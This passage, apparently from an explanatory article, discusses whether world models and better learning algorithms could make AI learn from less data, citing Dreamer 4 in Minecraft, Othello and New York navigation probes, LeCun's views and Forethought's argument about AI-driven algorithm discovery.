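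The best evidence that world models reduce the data needed for learning comes from games. Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 (2025) on about 2,500 hours of recorded *Minecraft*, and it learned to obtain diamonds by practising entirely inside its own simulation of the game. It outperformed earlier agents that had learned from 100 times as much data. But a game has fixed rules, and no one has shown a similar reduction across the range of work that people do.

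Language models may also form world models without being trained to. In 2022 researchers trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. Another group trained transformers on driving directions in New York. The models' predictions were almost perfect, but the map implied by their internal activity contained impossible streets. Learning to predict the next token can thus produce a useful model of a simple world, but good predictions don't guarantee that the world model is accurate.

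LeCun sees problems with the objective, the architecture and the data, since he also wants networks to learn from video and action. His approach may not reduce the need for data at first. The head of one company that builds world models compares current ones to GPT-2, and to collect training data, some companies now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

### Whether AI could find a better learner

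Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the shortage of data may be temporary, even if nobody has yet identified what AI systems lack. AI systems that become good enough at AI research could look for a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. With such an algorithm, collecting enough examples of most jobs would take months instead of decades.

Forethought argues that a learning algorithm discovered on computer tasks could also work in the outside world, because learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks do not. A network trained on chess is of little use for Go, but AlphaZero mastered both games with the same learning algorithm. The transformer was designed for text and now also handles images and sound. Human learning evolved among hunter-gatherers, and people now use it to study string theory.

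These examples are all successes, and many learning methods have worked on one kind of problem and failed on others. Marblestone suggests that people may be better only at learning things that matter in a human world, such as what other people want, rather than at learning in general. If he is right, much of human learning efficiency comes from expectations fitted to that world, which an algorithm discovered inside a data centre might lack. A reasonable objection is that people can learn string theory, which none of their ancestors needed, though very few ever do.

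The argument also depends on AI becoming a capable researcher before it can learn efficiently. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could delay this stage, because there is plenty of published code but much less material showing how good researchers decide what to try. It also expects a problem once AI systems start inventing new methods. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, and a newly invented replacement would have none.
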